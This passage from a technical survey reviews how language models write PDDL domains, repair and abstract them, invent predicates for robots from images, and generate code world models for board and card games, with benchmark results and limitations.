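Their own benchmark, NL-pddlgym, avoids both problems. The system receives descriptions of the task without predicates, preconditions or effects. It writes the domain and problem files, a planner produces a plan, and a separate program carries it out under the task's true rules. PDDLCoder, the system they tested on it, can edit files, check syntax and run the planner in any order. It can also request a review from a second language-model agent, which receives the task description, the names and parameters of the actions, and the plan. The reviewer does not receive the PDDL files,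 so that it judges whether the plan makes sense for the task rather than how the files are written.

Laule and colleagues tested PDDLCoder on 106 problems with the language model DeepSeek v4 Flash:

| Version | Invalid syntax | No plan found | Plan fails when carried out | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 |
| Without the plan reviewer | 3 | 2 | 28 | 73 |
| With file-editing tools only | 12 | 7 | 19 | 68 |

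The full system solved 89.6% of the problems. In nine of its eleven failures, the planner found a plan and so reported no error. Without the reviewer, this happened in 28 of 33 failures. These results fit the argument about missing preconditions, although other errors can also lead to plans that fail.

The reviewer helped most in a domain where a robot moves coloured rings between pegs. The description leaves out the rule that a ring can't be moved while another lies on top of it, and many drafts left it out too. Success was 93% with the reviewer and 40% without it. Laule and colleagues created this domain themselves, so the language model is unlikely to have memorised a solution. But in the Tower of Hanoi domain, success was slightly higher without the reviewer (85%) than with it (75%). Each version ran only once per problem, so small differences may be due to chance.

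A language model that reviews plans can also miss the same faults as the writer. With Gemma 4 31b, PDDLCoder wrote valid syntax for 98 of the 106 problems, but 31 of its plans failed when carried out, often because the reviewer had missed a fault.

Writing PDDL did better than planning directly in the 2023 comparison, but these results show that it is no longer better by default. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 74.5% of the problems by reasoning step by step, without any PDDL. Two earlier methods of writing PDDL, adapted to the same model, solved 45.3% and 34.9%. However, step-by-step reasoning failed on problems with more than 100 objects, while PDDLCoder solved the largest problem in the test.

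### Repairing a faulty domain

If people can supply test plans, a program can use them to repair semantic errors. A positive test plan must run and reach the goal. A negative one must fail at a specified step, so it can reveal a missing precondition. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, 2026) compared two ways of making such repairs on 12 domains from planning competitions. Earlier researchers had introduced the errors by adding and removing preconditions and effects at random.

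The symbolic method finds the edits that could fix each failed test, then looks for the smallest set of edits that satisfies all the tests. It ignores the names of actions and predicates, which a language model can use. For example, if an action called "pick-up" doesn't require an empty hand, the name alone suggests that a precondition is missing.

| Method | F1 against the true repairs | Tests passed |
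|---|---|---|
| Symbolic method | 0.49 | 100%, by design |
| GLM 5.2, without the test plans | 0.87 | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with the test plans | 0.82 | 92% |

The language-model results are the best for each kind of prompt, and both used high reasoning effort. At the default effort and without test plans, the best F1 rose from 0.53 among 2025 models to 0.85 among 2026 models.

The symbolic method passed every test but had a low F1, which shows that a domain can pass all the tests and still differ from the intended one. The language models came closer to the intended domain but failed some of the tests. On Thoughtful, a domain based on a form of solitaire, both models passed only 6% of the tests. This can happen even with a high F1, because one wrong precondition on a common action can invalidate most of the plans that use it.

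Giving GLM 5.2 the test plans lowered its F1, from 0.87 to 0.82 at high effort. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher suggest that long plans may strain a model's context window and that working through many of them at once is difficult. They recommend a combined system, which they have not yet built, in which a language model ranks the plausible repairs and a symbolic program guarantees that the tests pass.

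Two features of the benchmark may inflate the language models' scores. The domains are public, so the models could be recalling parts of the original files, as Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher acknowledge. The faults are also random, and a random deletion often leaves an action that doesn't match its name, which may make the fault easier to spot. By contrast, the rules missing from a domain drafted by a language model tend to be ones the model overlooked, and a similar model may overlook them again during the repair.

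### Asking for a coarser domain

A language model can also start from a detailed and correct PDDL file and write a simpler one. This isolates the choice of abstraction, because the detailed file provides the full set of distinctions for comparison. Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*, gave GPT-4o a detailed domain, a problem and a purpose, such as leaving out information about a hotel room's view. They wrote 35 new examples and ran each five times. Experts scored how many of the required changes GPT-4o made correctly. The averages below give equal weight to every example in a category. The prompts included one worked example, except in the first row, where they included none.

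| Change | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Drop a parameter | book a room without specifying its view | 99.7% |
| Merge alternative actions | booking a hotel or an Airbnb becomes booking accommodation | 97% |
| Merge a sequence of actions | entering a username and a password becomes logging in | 80% |
| Merge alternative sequences | scheduling a hall and lecturing there, or installing software and lecturing online, becomes teaching a workshop | 61% |

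GPT-4o usually merged the actions correctly but had more trouble with the predicates. The workshop example requires one predicate that is true if the hall is booked and the lecture has taken place there, or if the software is installed and the lecture has taken place online. GPT-4o often failed to construct such a predicate, and sometimes put an "or" in the action's preconditions instead, although the prompt prohibited this. It rarely changed anything that should have stayed the same.

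In the category with alternative sequences, GPT-4o's explanation of its choices sometimes didn't match the domain it had written, though Banihashemi and colleagues don't report how often. People who review the explanation instead of the PDDL may therefore approve a rule that the planner never uses. Guan and colleagues' English translations carry a similar risk, since their reviewers also rely on a language model to describe the PDDL file accurately.

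Soundness is a formal standard for abstractions of this kind. It relies on a refinement mapping, which links each abstract action to a procedure made up of detailed actions and each abstract predicate to a condition on the detailed state. The abstraction is sound if the two levels match step by step under this mapping, which ensures that every abstract plan has a detailed version that works. In the study by Banihashemi and colleagues, the experts compared GPT-4o's answers with a sample solution, allowing for other correct answers. The researchers did not ask GPT-4o for the mapping or verify soundness.

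People still made an important part of the choice in this study, because they stated the purpose that determined what GPT-4o could ignore. When the purpose was vague, the result was harder to predict. For a delivery robot, GPT-4o sometimes merged everything into one action for picking up and delivering an order, when the researchers wanted two. A more detailed description fixed this. The researchers also left open how general a merged type should be. For example, carrots and broccoli could become vegetables, plant-based food or food.

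*Abstraction Generation for Generalized Planning with Pretrained Large Language Models* describes the harder task of finding one abstraction that works for many problems. It uses qualitative numeric planning, in which actions increase or decrease a quantity by an unspecified amount. For a robot that carries balls between rooms, GPT-5.2 defined N as the number of balls not yet in their target rooms. Three true-or-false features record whether the robot is holding a ball, is in a room with a ball to collect, and is in the target room of a ball it holds. The robot finds a ball, picks it up, carries it to its target room and drops it, then repeats these steps until N is zero. This plan doesn't depend on how many balls or rooms there are.

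An automated debugger runs four checks on the proposed abstraction:

1. A solver must find a policy for the abstract problem.
2. The policy must solve the abstract version of each training problem.
3. Every step of the resulting plan must correspond to an available action in the detailed problem.
4. The detailed plan must reach the goal.

After a failure, the language model gets an error message and tries again, up to ten times. The table shows the share of new problems that GPT-5.2's abstractions solved, averaged over four runs with ten problems each.

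| Domain | Without debugging | With debugging |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 70% | 100% |
| Heavy (stacking by weight) | 75% | 100% |
| Ferry | 15% | 100% |
| Gripper (carrying balls) | 0% | 85% |
| Miconic (elevators) | 0% | 40% |
| Spanner | 0% | 0% |
| Forest | 0% | 0% |

Debugging made a large difference in five domains but could not help in the other two. Forest requires the distance between two positions, which the feature language cannot express. In Spanner, an agent walks down a one-way corridor, collects spanners and uses them to tighten nuts. GPT-5.2 proposed an abstract action for walking to the next spanner, which may take several steps, but the method allows each abstract action to stand for only one detailed action. GPT-5.2 also often failed to account for the agent being unable to return for a spanner it has passed.

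Successful debugging doesn't guarantee a correct abstraction. An abstraction's solution works for every problem if the abstraction is sound for all of them, but the debugger checked only two training problems per domain. A new problem can depend on a distinction that neither training problem required.

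## Inventing predicates from images and experience

A PDDL planner starts from a list of true facts, but a robot has only camera images. The robot usually also has a few built-in skills, such as picking up an object or pressing a button, which the planner must order to reach the goal. The planner therefore needs predicates that describe when each skill will work and what it will change, and the robot needs a way to tell from an image whether each predicate is true.

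If x is the robot's raw state, meaning an image plus measurements such as object positions, and Ψ is the chosen set of predicates, the abstract state is

φ(x) = {ψ(o₁, …, oₘ) : ψ is in Ψ and ψ(o₁, …, oₘ) is true in x}

where o₁ to oₘ are objects.

### Predicates that combine code with questions

*VisualPredicator* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) represents each predicate as a short Python function that can query a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images. The function for "the robot is holding this block" first checks the gripper's sensor and returns false if the fingers are open. Otherwise it crops the image to the robot and the block and queries the model about whether the robot is holding the block.

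Other functions use only the truth values of existing predicates. For example, a block counts as on a plate if it rests directly on the plate or on another block that is on the plate. Another function checks whether two plates hold the same number of blocks. The planner recalculates these derived predicates after each action, so the action models don't need to list them as effects.

A single image can be ambiguous, for example when the robot's arm hides the handle of a jug. The question therefore comes with the previous image, the previous answer and the last skill the robot used. Software also labels each object in the image with a number, so that "block 2" refers to only one object.

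### Learning from plans that fail

VisualPredicator starts with the predicates that describe its goals and with action models that have almost no preconditions or effects. It then repeats four steps until none of its plans fail or it runs out of rounds:

1. The robot plans and acts in the training tasks, and records where each skill succeeded or failed.
2. If the results have not improved, the vision-language model proposes more predicates.
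3. A search selects a subset of all the candidates so far.
4. A learning algorithm fits each skill's preconditions and effects to the record.

The models propose predicates in response to three kinds of prompt. In the first, they compare states where a skill worked with states where it failed, but they often struggled to find the difference. In the second, they describe what changed between images taken before and after a successful use of a skill. This is easier, but it misses properties that no skill changes, such as a block's material. In the third, they suggest logical extensions of existing predicates.

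VisualPredicator learns a skill's preconditions by searching for the smallest set of conditions that separates successes from failures. An older algorithm kept every condition that was true whenever the skill succeeded. If a robot learns to make coffee with one cup, the older algorithm can require the jug to be in the machine before every pour. With several cups, the robot then keeps returning the jug to the machine, which almost doubles the length of its plans. Searching for the smallest set raised success from 12% to 96% in a block-stacking domain and from 46% to 97% in a domain with heavy blocks, but made no difference in the other three domains.

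In one coffee-making run, the robot began with 800 failed plans. After eight rounds it had none, and the search had kept 9 of 46 candidate predicates.

### Results in five simulated domains

The test tasks had more objects and harder goals than the training tasks. The table shows the percentage of them solved. "Object features only" is a symbolic version of the same system, without derived predicates or questions about images.

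| Domain | VisualPredicator | Object features only | No invention | Hand-written predicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover (put blocks on targets) | 100 | 100 | 68 | 100 |
| Blocks (build towers) | 96 | 7 | 1 | 94 |
| Cover Heavy (some blocks are too heavy) | 97 | 46 | 37 | 100 |
| Coffee (fill two or three cups) | 65 | 68 | 0 | 99 |
| Balance (equalise two plates to start a machine) | 100 | 20 | 25 | 100 |

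Liang and colleagues also report better results in every domain than two systems without predicates. MAPLE, a hierarchical reinforcement learning method that learns the value of using each skill, did poorly with a similar amount of experience, even on tasks like those in training. ViLa, which asks a vision-language model for a plan directly, tried to take blocks from the middle of a stack and to grasp jugs from the wrong side. ViLa had no chance to learn from its mistakes, so its results don't show what the same model could do with practice.

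The advantage over symbolic invention is harder to interpret because the symbolic version lacks both images and derived predicates. Liang and colleagues attribute its failure in Balance mainly to the missing derived predicates. In Blocks, they suspect that long lists of object measurements overwhelmed the proposer. Cover Heavy gives the clearest evidence that images help, because the object features do not reveal which blocks are heavy. Even there, the robot recognises heavy blocks by their colour, so a heavy block in the light blocks' colour would fool it. In Coffee, the symbolic version did slightly better than the image-based one, and both did much worse than hand-written predicates.

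### Choosing among the candidates

*From Pixels to Predicates* (Athalye, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) studies how to select predicates without exploration. Its system, pix2pred, learns from 3 to 12 demonstrations. It asks a vision-language model for every statement that might matter, along with synonyms and antonyms, which produces over 100 predicates in most domains. A search starts with none of them, repeatedly adds the one that improves a score the most, and stops when the improvement falls below a threshold.

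The system scores a subset of predicates by learning action models with them and planning the demonstrated tasks again. The score is better if the planner reproduces the demonstrated plans and examines few states. VisualPredicator can't use this score at first because it may not have any successful plans. Its initial score is the share of recorded attempts that the action models classify correctly, minus a small penalty for each predicate.

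Liang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *ExoPredicator*, extend the idea to changes that continue without the robot, such as a jug filling under a tap. Their system looks for the predicates Ψ that maximise

p(D | L(Ψ)) · p(L(Ψ)) · p(Ψ)

where D is the recorded experience and L(Ψ) is the set of causal processes learned with those predicates. The first factor rewards a good fit to the record, and the other two favour simple processes and few predicates. ExoPredicator solved nearly all the test tasks in three domains and over 80% in the other two.

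A small example shows what such a search keeps. A robot has to put a cup in a cupboard. It already has predicates for holding a cup and for a cup being in the cupboard, and the proposer suggests three more:

- Open: the cupboard is open.
- Blue: the cup is blue.
- HasSpace: the cupboard has room for another cup.

In each of four demonstrations, a person opens a closed cupboard, picks up a cup and puts it inside. Two of the cups are blue and two are white, and the cupboard always has plenty of room. Suppose that a subset of the predicates receives a penalty of one point for each state the planner examines, ten for each demonstration it fails to reproduce and one for each added predicate. A skill's preconditions are whatever was true every time it succeeded.

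| Added predicates | States examined | Plans not reproduced | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 4 | 48 |
| Blue | 8 | 4 | 49 |
| HasSpace | 8 | 4 | 49 |
| Open | 12 | 0 | 13 |
| Open and Blue | 12 | 0 | 14 |
| Open and HasSpace | 12 | 0 | 14 |

Without "Open", opening the cupboard changes nothing in the abstract state, so the planner skips it. The search therefore adds "Open" first. Adding either of the other predicates would then raise the quantity being minimized by one, so the search stops.

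The search has dropped the irrelevant predicate "Blue", but it has also dropped "HasSpace", which is relevant. When the robot meets a full cupboard, it will open the door, pick up the cup and try to push it in. The demonstrations contained enough information to learn the correct rule, because "HasSpace" was true every time and would have become a precondition if the search had kept it. The search discarded it because the planner could reproduce every demonstration without it. If one more demonstration showed the person first removing a plate from a full cupboard, the search would keep "HasSpace", because the one-point penalty for including it would be smaller than the ten-point penalty for failing to reproduce that plan.

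### What selection can and cannot do

Selecting a subset of predicates is valuable when too many are proposed. Without selection, pix2pred failed completely because its learned action models overfitted to the many predicates. Letting the vision-language model choose the subset worked less well than choosing it by search. In a burger-making game, the model kept "cooked", "raw" and "available", though the last two were redundant or hard to recognize consistently. The search can choose between near-synonyms by how well they work, and it kept only "cooked" to describe the patty.

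Useful predicates can also help in situations that the demonstrations never showed. About half of the burger test tasks started with the robot already holding something, which never happened in training. Pix2pred had invented a predicate for an empty hand because the robot needs an empty hand to pick things up, so its plans began by putting the object down. ViLa's plans did not, even with the demonstrations in its prompt. A planner can handle new combinations of distinctions that the data already required, but a full cupboard depends on a distinction that the data did not require.

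The search can only select predicates that are in the pool, and Athalye and colleagues say their method fails when a needed one is missing. They ask the model for synonyms and antonyms partly to make the pool more diverse. But a larger pool slows the search. When the model proposed as many as 1,000 statements for the real-robot tasks, they limited it to 25 per demonstration.

Methods for handling noise can also remove rare cases. In the real-robot experiments, pix2pred discarded any action model that covered less than 40% of the recorded uses of its skill. At most two action models per skill can meet this threshold, so an effect that occurs in a tenth of the demonstrations is lost even if the robot detects it perfectly.

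ExoPredicator prompts the model for conditions that prevent failure, even if the demonstration shows no failure. This may add "HasSpace" to the candidate pool, but the predicate must still score well enough to be selected. The system creates the pool only once, from the initial demonstrations, so later failures can change which candidates it selects but can't add new ones.

One of ExoPredicator's errors is an omission of this kind. In a domain about boiling water, the tap can spill if there is no jug beneath it or if the jug is full, but ExoPredicator learned only the first cause. This is probably because its learning algorithm allows only one outside process for each effect, so it would need a single predicate that covers both situations. Liang and colleagues accept this limit to keep the search manageable and say that more nuanced predicates can make up for it.

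People can supply some of what a robot's experience lacks. In InterPreT, a 2024 system by Muzhi Han and colleagues, the robot learns predicates from a person's language feedback, so someone who has seen a full cupboard could mention it before the robot encounters one. Exploration can also help, but only if a training task includes a full cupboard. A failed attempt to use the cupboard would then be evidence against VisualPredicator's action models.

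### When the robot misreads a useful predicate

A correct predicate is of little use if the robot can't determine whether it holds. For Cover Heavy, Liang and colleagues originally gave the light and heavy blocks different materials, such as wood and metal. The proposer suggested the right predicates, but the vision-language model could not read them reliably from the images. White and black blocks didn't solve the problem, so they settled on green and red ones. In Coffee, the model could not detect whether the jug was full, so the researchers supplied that predicate themselves. The results for these two domains therefore overstate what the system can invent unaided.

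Selection offers some protection, because a predicate that the model reads erratically usually scores badly, and a reworded version may replace it. But selection happens only during training, and new scenes can produce new errors. Even a small error rate matters when a state contains many statements. If a model reads each of 20 statements correctly 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole state right only 67% of the time. Some of these errors, though not all, will affect the plan.

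Athalye and colleagues tested pix2pred on a Spot robot that cleaned a table and operated a juicer. Pix2pred produced correct plans in 15 of 15 cleaning trials and 10 of 15 juicing trials, while ViLa, given the same demonstrations, did so in 11 and 5. Every pix2pred failure came from a misread predicate. For the juicing task, the researchers marked the two areas on the table because the model could not judge whether a cup was under the correct valve.

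In *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave pix2pred the right predicates and left GPT-4o to judge whether each was true. In new scenes, pix2pred produced a working plan for 33% of table-cleaning tasks and 18% of tasks that involved retrieving objects from clutter. When they also supplied some of the correct truth values, success rose to 73% and 87%. Judging truth values was therefore a major obstacle in these scenes, even with the right predicates. The comparison comes from the developers of a rival system. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model, and a newer one might do better.

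### Combining proposed and learned predicates

A system can also learn an abstraction without naming its parts. In PARL, the robot system whose language model only parses instructions, a neural network turns each object's shape and colour into a list of numbers. Liu and colleagues chose this form because it can capture geometric facts, such as whether a sink has room for another object. PARL can thus learn something like "HasSpace" without anyone proposing it, provided that the training data includes failed attempts. But people can't read the result as a list of conditions, so an omission is harder to find.

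UniPred, a system Wang, Li and colleagues introduced in December 2025, keeps separate predicates but learns to recognise them. For each predicate, a language model suggests only which skills make it true, which make it false and which leave it unchanged. A neural network then trains on unlabelled images taken before and after each skill is used, to find a visible property that follows this pattern.

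Suppose the language model suggests a property of the robot that picking makes false and placing makes true. The network can fit this by recognising an empty hand. If the language model instead suggests that picking makes the property true and placing leaves it unchanged, the sequence pick, place, pick is contradictory, because the property must be false before the second pick but nothing has made it false since the first. The network's error then stays high, and the language model uses that error to revise its suggestion.

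A search then selects predicates by how well they support planning, as in pix2pred. It also considers statements about whole groups of objects, such as "no toys are on the table", which must be true before the robot wipes the table. Earlier methods handled these badly because removing a toy makes the statement true only if that toy was the last one. UniPred works out whether the statement is true from the individual toys after each action.

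In new scenes, UniPred produced working plans for 92% of the table-cleaning tasks and 98% of the retrieval tasks, after 20 demonstrations of each. IVNTR, an earlier system that finds the same kind of pattern without a language model, reached 90% and 96% when Wang and colleagues gave it UniPred's selection method. In three simulated domains, UniPred learned three to four times as fast as IVNTR, so the language model seems to improve speed more than accuracy.

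Checking and revising the language model's suggestions matters more than the first suggestion. Across four simulated domains, UniPred solved 94% of the test tasks, but only 25% when the model had a single attempt. UniPred still solved 94% when the model was given only a pass or fail result for each suggestion, without the size of the error, but it took about 16% longer.

A system that learns predicates from changes can't identify a property that none of its skills change. UniPred takes such predicates as given, so a person would have to supply a predicate that distinguishes heavy blocks from light ones. On a physical robot, UniPred scored 0.78 in table cleaning and 0.87 in retrieval, where 1 means success on the first attempt at every task. A person choosing the skills for the same robot scored 0.87 and 0.95. Most of UniPred's failures occurred in situations unlike its demonstrations, where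 it misread a predicate and chose the wrong skill.

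## Translating game rules into a simulator

Board and card games avoid the problem of misread images because software can report every piece and card exactly. They also have written rules, which a language model can translate into a code world model for a planner to search. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on ten games in *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025). They invented four of the games so that the language model could not have seen code for them during training.

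### An earlier method for a single agent

Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, had already done something similar for tasks with one agent, no chance events and no hidden information. In their method, the language model writes a function that takes a state and an action, and predicts the next state, the reward and whether the task has ended. The acceptance test compares these predictions with N recorded transitions:

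A = (1/N) Σ ⅓ (state correct + reward correct + ending correct)

Each term in the brackets is 1 if the prediction matches the record and 0 if it doesn't.

At each step, GIF-MCTS prompts the language model to continue a partly written program, improve one that mispredicted a transition, or fix one that crashed. It chooses among these actions using Monte Carlo tree search, which tries options more often when they have done well so far.

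Dainese and colleagues tested the programs on 18 control tasks, using about ten recorded attempts for most of them. They scored the resulting agents on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the same planner with the true environment. On tasks with a fixed set of actions, the programs written by GPT-4 Turbo had an average accuracy of 0.91, and the agents had an average score of 0.81. On tasks with continuous actions, such as moving a simulated body, the averages were only 0.40 and 0.26.

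A program's accuracy was always higher than the agent's score unless the program was perfect. Dainese and colleagues attribute this partly to mistakes about how a task ends, since endings are rare in the recordings. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and gives a reward only at the last one. A program that misses both the reward and the ending at that step still has an accuracy of 99.3%, but a planner that uses it never finds a reward.

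### The functions in a game simulator

Lehrach and colleagues extended the approach to two-player games with dice, shuffled decks and hidden cards. The language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes these Python functions:

| Function | What it returns |
|---|---|
| `apply_action` | the state after a move |
| `get_legal_actions` | the moves available |
| `get_current_player` | whose turn it is, or a code for chance or the end of the game |
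| `get_player_name` | the name that goes with that code |
| `get_rewards` | each player's reward |
| `get_observations` | what each player can see |
| `resample_history` (games with hidden information) | one possible sequence of all moves and deals, given what one player has seen |
| `value_function` (optional) | an estimate of how good a position is for a player |

The functions follow the conventions of OpenSpiel, a library of games for research. OpenSpiel treats chance as an extra player whose moves are dice rolls and deals. Given the roll or deal, the next state is certain, so an exact test is still possible.

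### From five recorded games to a working program

The agent first plays five games with random moves. Software turns every step of these games into unit tests, which are automatic checks of a program's output. In tic-tac-toe, for example, a recording might show an empty board, a move to the centre and the resulting board. The test gives `apply_action` the empty board and the move, and checks that it returns the recorded board. Other tests check the rewards, the legal moves and what each player sees. Transition accuracy is the share of these tests that the program passes.

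If a test fails, Gemini receives the program, the failed test and Python's error message, and writes a new version. This continues until every test passes or the system has made 500 attempts. Lehrach and colleagues keep all the versions in a tree and use Thompson sampling to choose which to revise next, as an earlier system called WorldCoder did. Revising the program in one long conversation would be simpler, but would make it harder to abandon a bad idea.

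In the form that Dainese and colleagues describe, a program that passes a share r of the tests gets the probability distribution

Beta(1 + 5r, 1 + 5(1 − r))

The system draws a random number from each program's distribution and revises the program with the highest draw. A program that passes 90% of the tests has an average draw of 0.79, and one that passes 30% has an average of 0.36, so the system usually revises the better program but sometimes revises the other. It also updates a program's distribution each time it selects that program, so that it doesn't keep revising one that has stopped improving.

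### Searching for a move

During a game, the agent uses Monte Carlo tree search again, this time to choose moves. It runs 1,000 simulations inside the program before each move. A simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly picks the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c √(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the average result of that move so far, N(s) is the number of visits to the position, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the move there, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the agent estimates the position's value by playing ten random games from there or by calling `value_function`. It then updates the average for each move that led there.

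Gemini writes several value functions, and the agent chooses one by having copies of itself play each other inside the program. Value functions helped in only two games, a larger version of tic-tac-toe and a bargaining game.

### Guessing hidden cards

The search needs a complete state to start from, but a card player can't see the opponent's hand. The inference function, `resample_history`, takes everything one player has seen and done and returns a full sequence of deals and moves that could have produced it. The agent replays this sequence in the program to get a complete state. Different simulations can start from different guesses, and the search averages the results over all the states that the player cannot tell apart.

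The unit test for an inference function replays the function's guess and checks that the player would have seen and done exactly what the record shows. A guess that passes is possible but not necessarily likely. For example, in a poker game with one jack, one queen and one king, an agent holding the queen faces an opponent who is equally likely to have the jack or the king. A function that always guesses the jack would pass the test at the agent's first decision, but an agent using it would bet as if it couldn't lose.

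Lehrach and colleagues also tried a function that estimates only the current state, not the moves that led to it. This function is easier to write, but it can return a state that no legal sequence of moves could produce.

### Open and closed decks

In the "open deck" setting, the five recorded games include all the hidden cards, but the agent still can't see hidden cards when it plays. In the "closed deck" setting, the recordings contain only what one player saw and did.

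With a closed deck, the software can't check transitions between hidden states. It still runs the inference test, but both parts of that test are now unverified. The inference function turns observations into a hidden history, and the simulator turns that history back into observations. A second test plays random games to check that the program doesn't crash and that every game ends. The written rules and the required functions are supposed to keep Gemini from passing both tests with a program that has little to do with the game.

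### How accurate the programs were

The researchers tested the finished programs on 10,000 transitions from 100 new games. Some players in these games moved at random and others used tree search with the true rules, so the test included some skilled play.

In the five games without hidden information, accuracy was 99.9% for backgammon and 100% for the others. Gemini needed 2 to 17 calls on average. The table shows the open-deck results for the other five games.

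| Game | Transition accuracy, recorded games | Transition accuracy, new games | Inference accuracy, new games | Calls to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 23 |
| Leduc poker (a six-card game) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4 |
| Quadranto (new) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 6 |
| Hand of War (new) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 144 |
| Gin rummy | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 500 |

The gin rummy figures come from the paper's table, but the text gives 84% and 79% for transition accuracy. Gemini used all 500 attempts without passing the tests. Lehrach and colleagues suspect that the scoring was too complicated, because it has several stages that depend on each other.

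The new games did about as well as the familiar ones, which suggests that Gemini was not just recalling published code.

Closed-deck programs were less reliable. In bargaining, inference accuracy was 1.00 on the recorded games but only 0.67 on new ones. Leduc poker and Quadranto stayed above 0.95, while gin rummy fell to about 0.10. The description of bargaining may partly explain its lower accuracy on new games. Two players divide a pool of items that they value differently, but the rules Gemini received were general advice about haggling, such as being patient and starting with a low offer. Gemini had to infer almost everything else from five games or from its training.

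### How well the agents played

Lehrach and colleagues report that their agent beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro playing directly in nine of the ten games, all except Hand of War with an open deck. The next table gives wins, losses and draws over 200 games, with each player going first in half of them. In the last column, the agent's opponent is a planner that uses the true rules.

| Game | Against Gemini | Wins because Gemini forfeited | Against the true-rules planner |
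|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 200–0–0 | 200 | 15–185–0 |
| Connect Four | 200–0–0 | 3 | 97–103–0 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 5–0–195 | 0 | 0–0–200 |
| Larger tic-tac-toe (new) | 182–17–1 | 0 | 125–75–0 |
| Small chess variant (new) | 200–0–0 | 189 | 67–60–73 |
| Quadranto (new, open deck) | 166–26–8 | 16 | 17–10–173 |
| Hand of War (new, open deck) | 68–118–14 | 16 | 51–133–16 |

A player forfeits by attempting an illegal move or failing to produce one. Gemini forfeited every game of backgammon, most games of the chess variant and at least 99% of gin rummy games, so its opponent's wins in those games are weak evidence of good strategy. The gin rummy agent lost slightly, on average, to an opponent that chose legal moves at random. Connect Four and the larger tic-tac-toe provide much better evidence that planning helped, because almost none of the wins there were by forfeit.

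The experiment also did not give players a list of legal moves. Carter Wendelken, one of the researchers, said in a talk published by Snorkel AI, *Code World Models and AutoHarness for LLM Agents* (2026), that the team allowed no second attempts after an illegal move.

A much smaller program can prevent most of these forfeits. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a function that only checks whether a move is legal, and the language model has to choose again if it isn't. The checkers allowed no illegal moves in tests on 145 text-based games. In 16 two-player games, Flash with a checker won 56% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38%. Lou and colleagues think a full simulator is needlessly hard to write for complex games where a fairly simple strategy works. But a legality checker can't look ahead, so how well the system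 plays still depends on the language model.

The backgammon result against the true-rules planner is harder to explain. Lehrach and colleagues write that neither agent clearly wins in any of the games without hidden information, yet their agent lost 185 of 200 backgammon games even though its program was 99.9% accurate. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) disputes the idea that accuracy on random games guarantees good play.

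### Where the language model chooses the state

With an open deck, Gemini has little control over the state abstraction. The unit tests compare its predicted states with the recorded ones, so it must use their variables and format, which people chose when they wrote the original game.

A closed deck gives Gemini more freedom. The researchers supply the starting state and the observation format, but the program can represent everything else in any way that reproduces what the player saw. For example, it could store the order of a face-down pile, or leave the order undecided until someone draws a card. Both versions describe the same game, but the second stores less information.

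Lehrach and colleagues suggest that this freedom explains a surprising result in Hand of War, a card game in which the higher card wins each round. The agent did better against Gemini after training with a closed deck (95 wins and 67 losses) than with an open one (68 wins and 118 losses).

Forfeits could also explain why the agent lost fewer games with the closed deck. It forfeited 50 of the 118 games it lost with the open deck and none with the closed deck, which accounts for almost the whole difference in losses. Choosing a simpler state might have made the code less likely to fail, but it wasn't necessary to stop the forfeits. They also disappeared with an open deck when the agent used the simpler inference function, which guesses only the current state, even though the recorded games still fixed the state's format. The agent then won 85 games and lost 89.

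Freedom can also lead to an omission that the tests don't detect. In Lehrach and colleagues' closed-deck bargaining program, the inference function always sets the opponent's values for the three kinds of item to 3, 3 and 4. In the real game, these values are private and change each time. The function can still pass its tests, because they check only what the player saw, and a player never sees the opponent's values. The planner therefore uses the same opponent values in every game, even though the best offer depends on what the opponent wants.

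The published open-deck program draws the opponent's values at random, which at least represents the uncertainty about them. Its agent earned 8.9 points to Gemini's 3.3 when the agent went first, and 8.8 to 4.7 when it went second. The closed-deck results were closer, at 7.0 to 5.9 and 7.1 to 7.0. Each published program is only one sample, so it's unclear how much of the difference between the open-deck and closed-deck results comes from assumptions about the opponent.

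For games with hidden information, the researchers added another acceptance test. They generated five programs, built an agent from each and had the agents play each other, using one of the programs as a stand-in for the real game. They rejected any agent that did much worse than the best. This can remove an unusually bad program, but it is unlikely to reveal a mistake that all five share.

### Teaching a small model to write simulators

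In his talk, Wendelken said that larger language models wrote noticeably better simulators. In *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried to train Qwen2.5-3B, which is small enough to run on modest hardware, to write them too. The model had to write each simulator in one attempt, without testing and revising it.

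They assembled 30 games, used 23 for training and kept seven for testing. Qwen first learned to imitate correct programs. It then learned by reinforcement, with a reward based on four checks:

- The code is valid and contains all the functions (15% of the reward).
- It behaves consistently in 100 random games (25%).
- It agrees with about five short scenarios per game, which a larger language model wrote from the rules (30%).
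- Its inference function reproduces what a player saw (30%).

The scenarios make it possible to test a new game without recordings. However, if the larger model gets a rule wrong, a correct simulator fails the test.

| Model | Overall | Valid code | Random games | Rules | Hidden information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 47.3% | 77.5% | 70.2% | 8.5% | 3.3% |
| Qwen after training | 53.2% | 86.3% | 75.1% | 14.4% | 5.3% |
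| GPT-4o | 66.7% | 98.4% | 84.6% | 33.8% | 14.0% |

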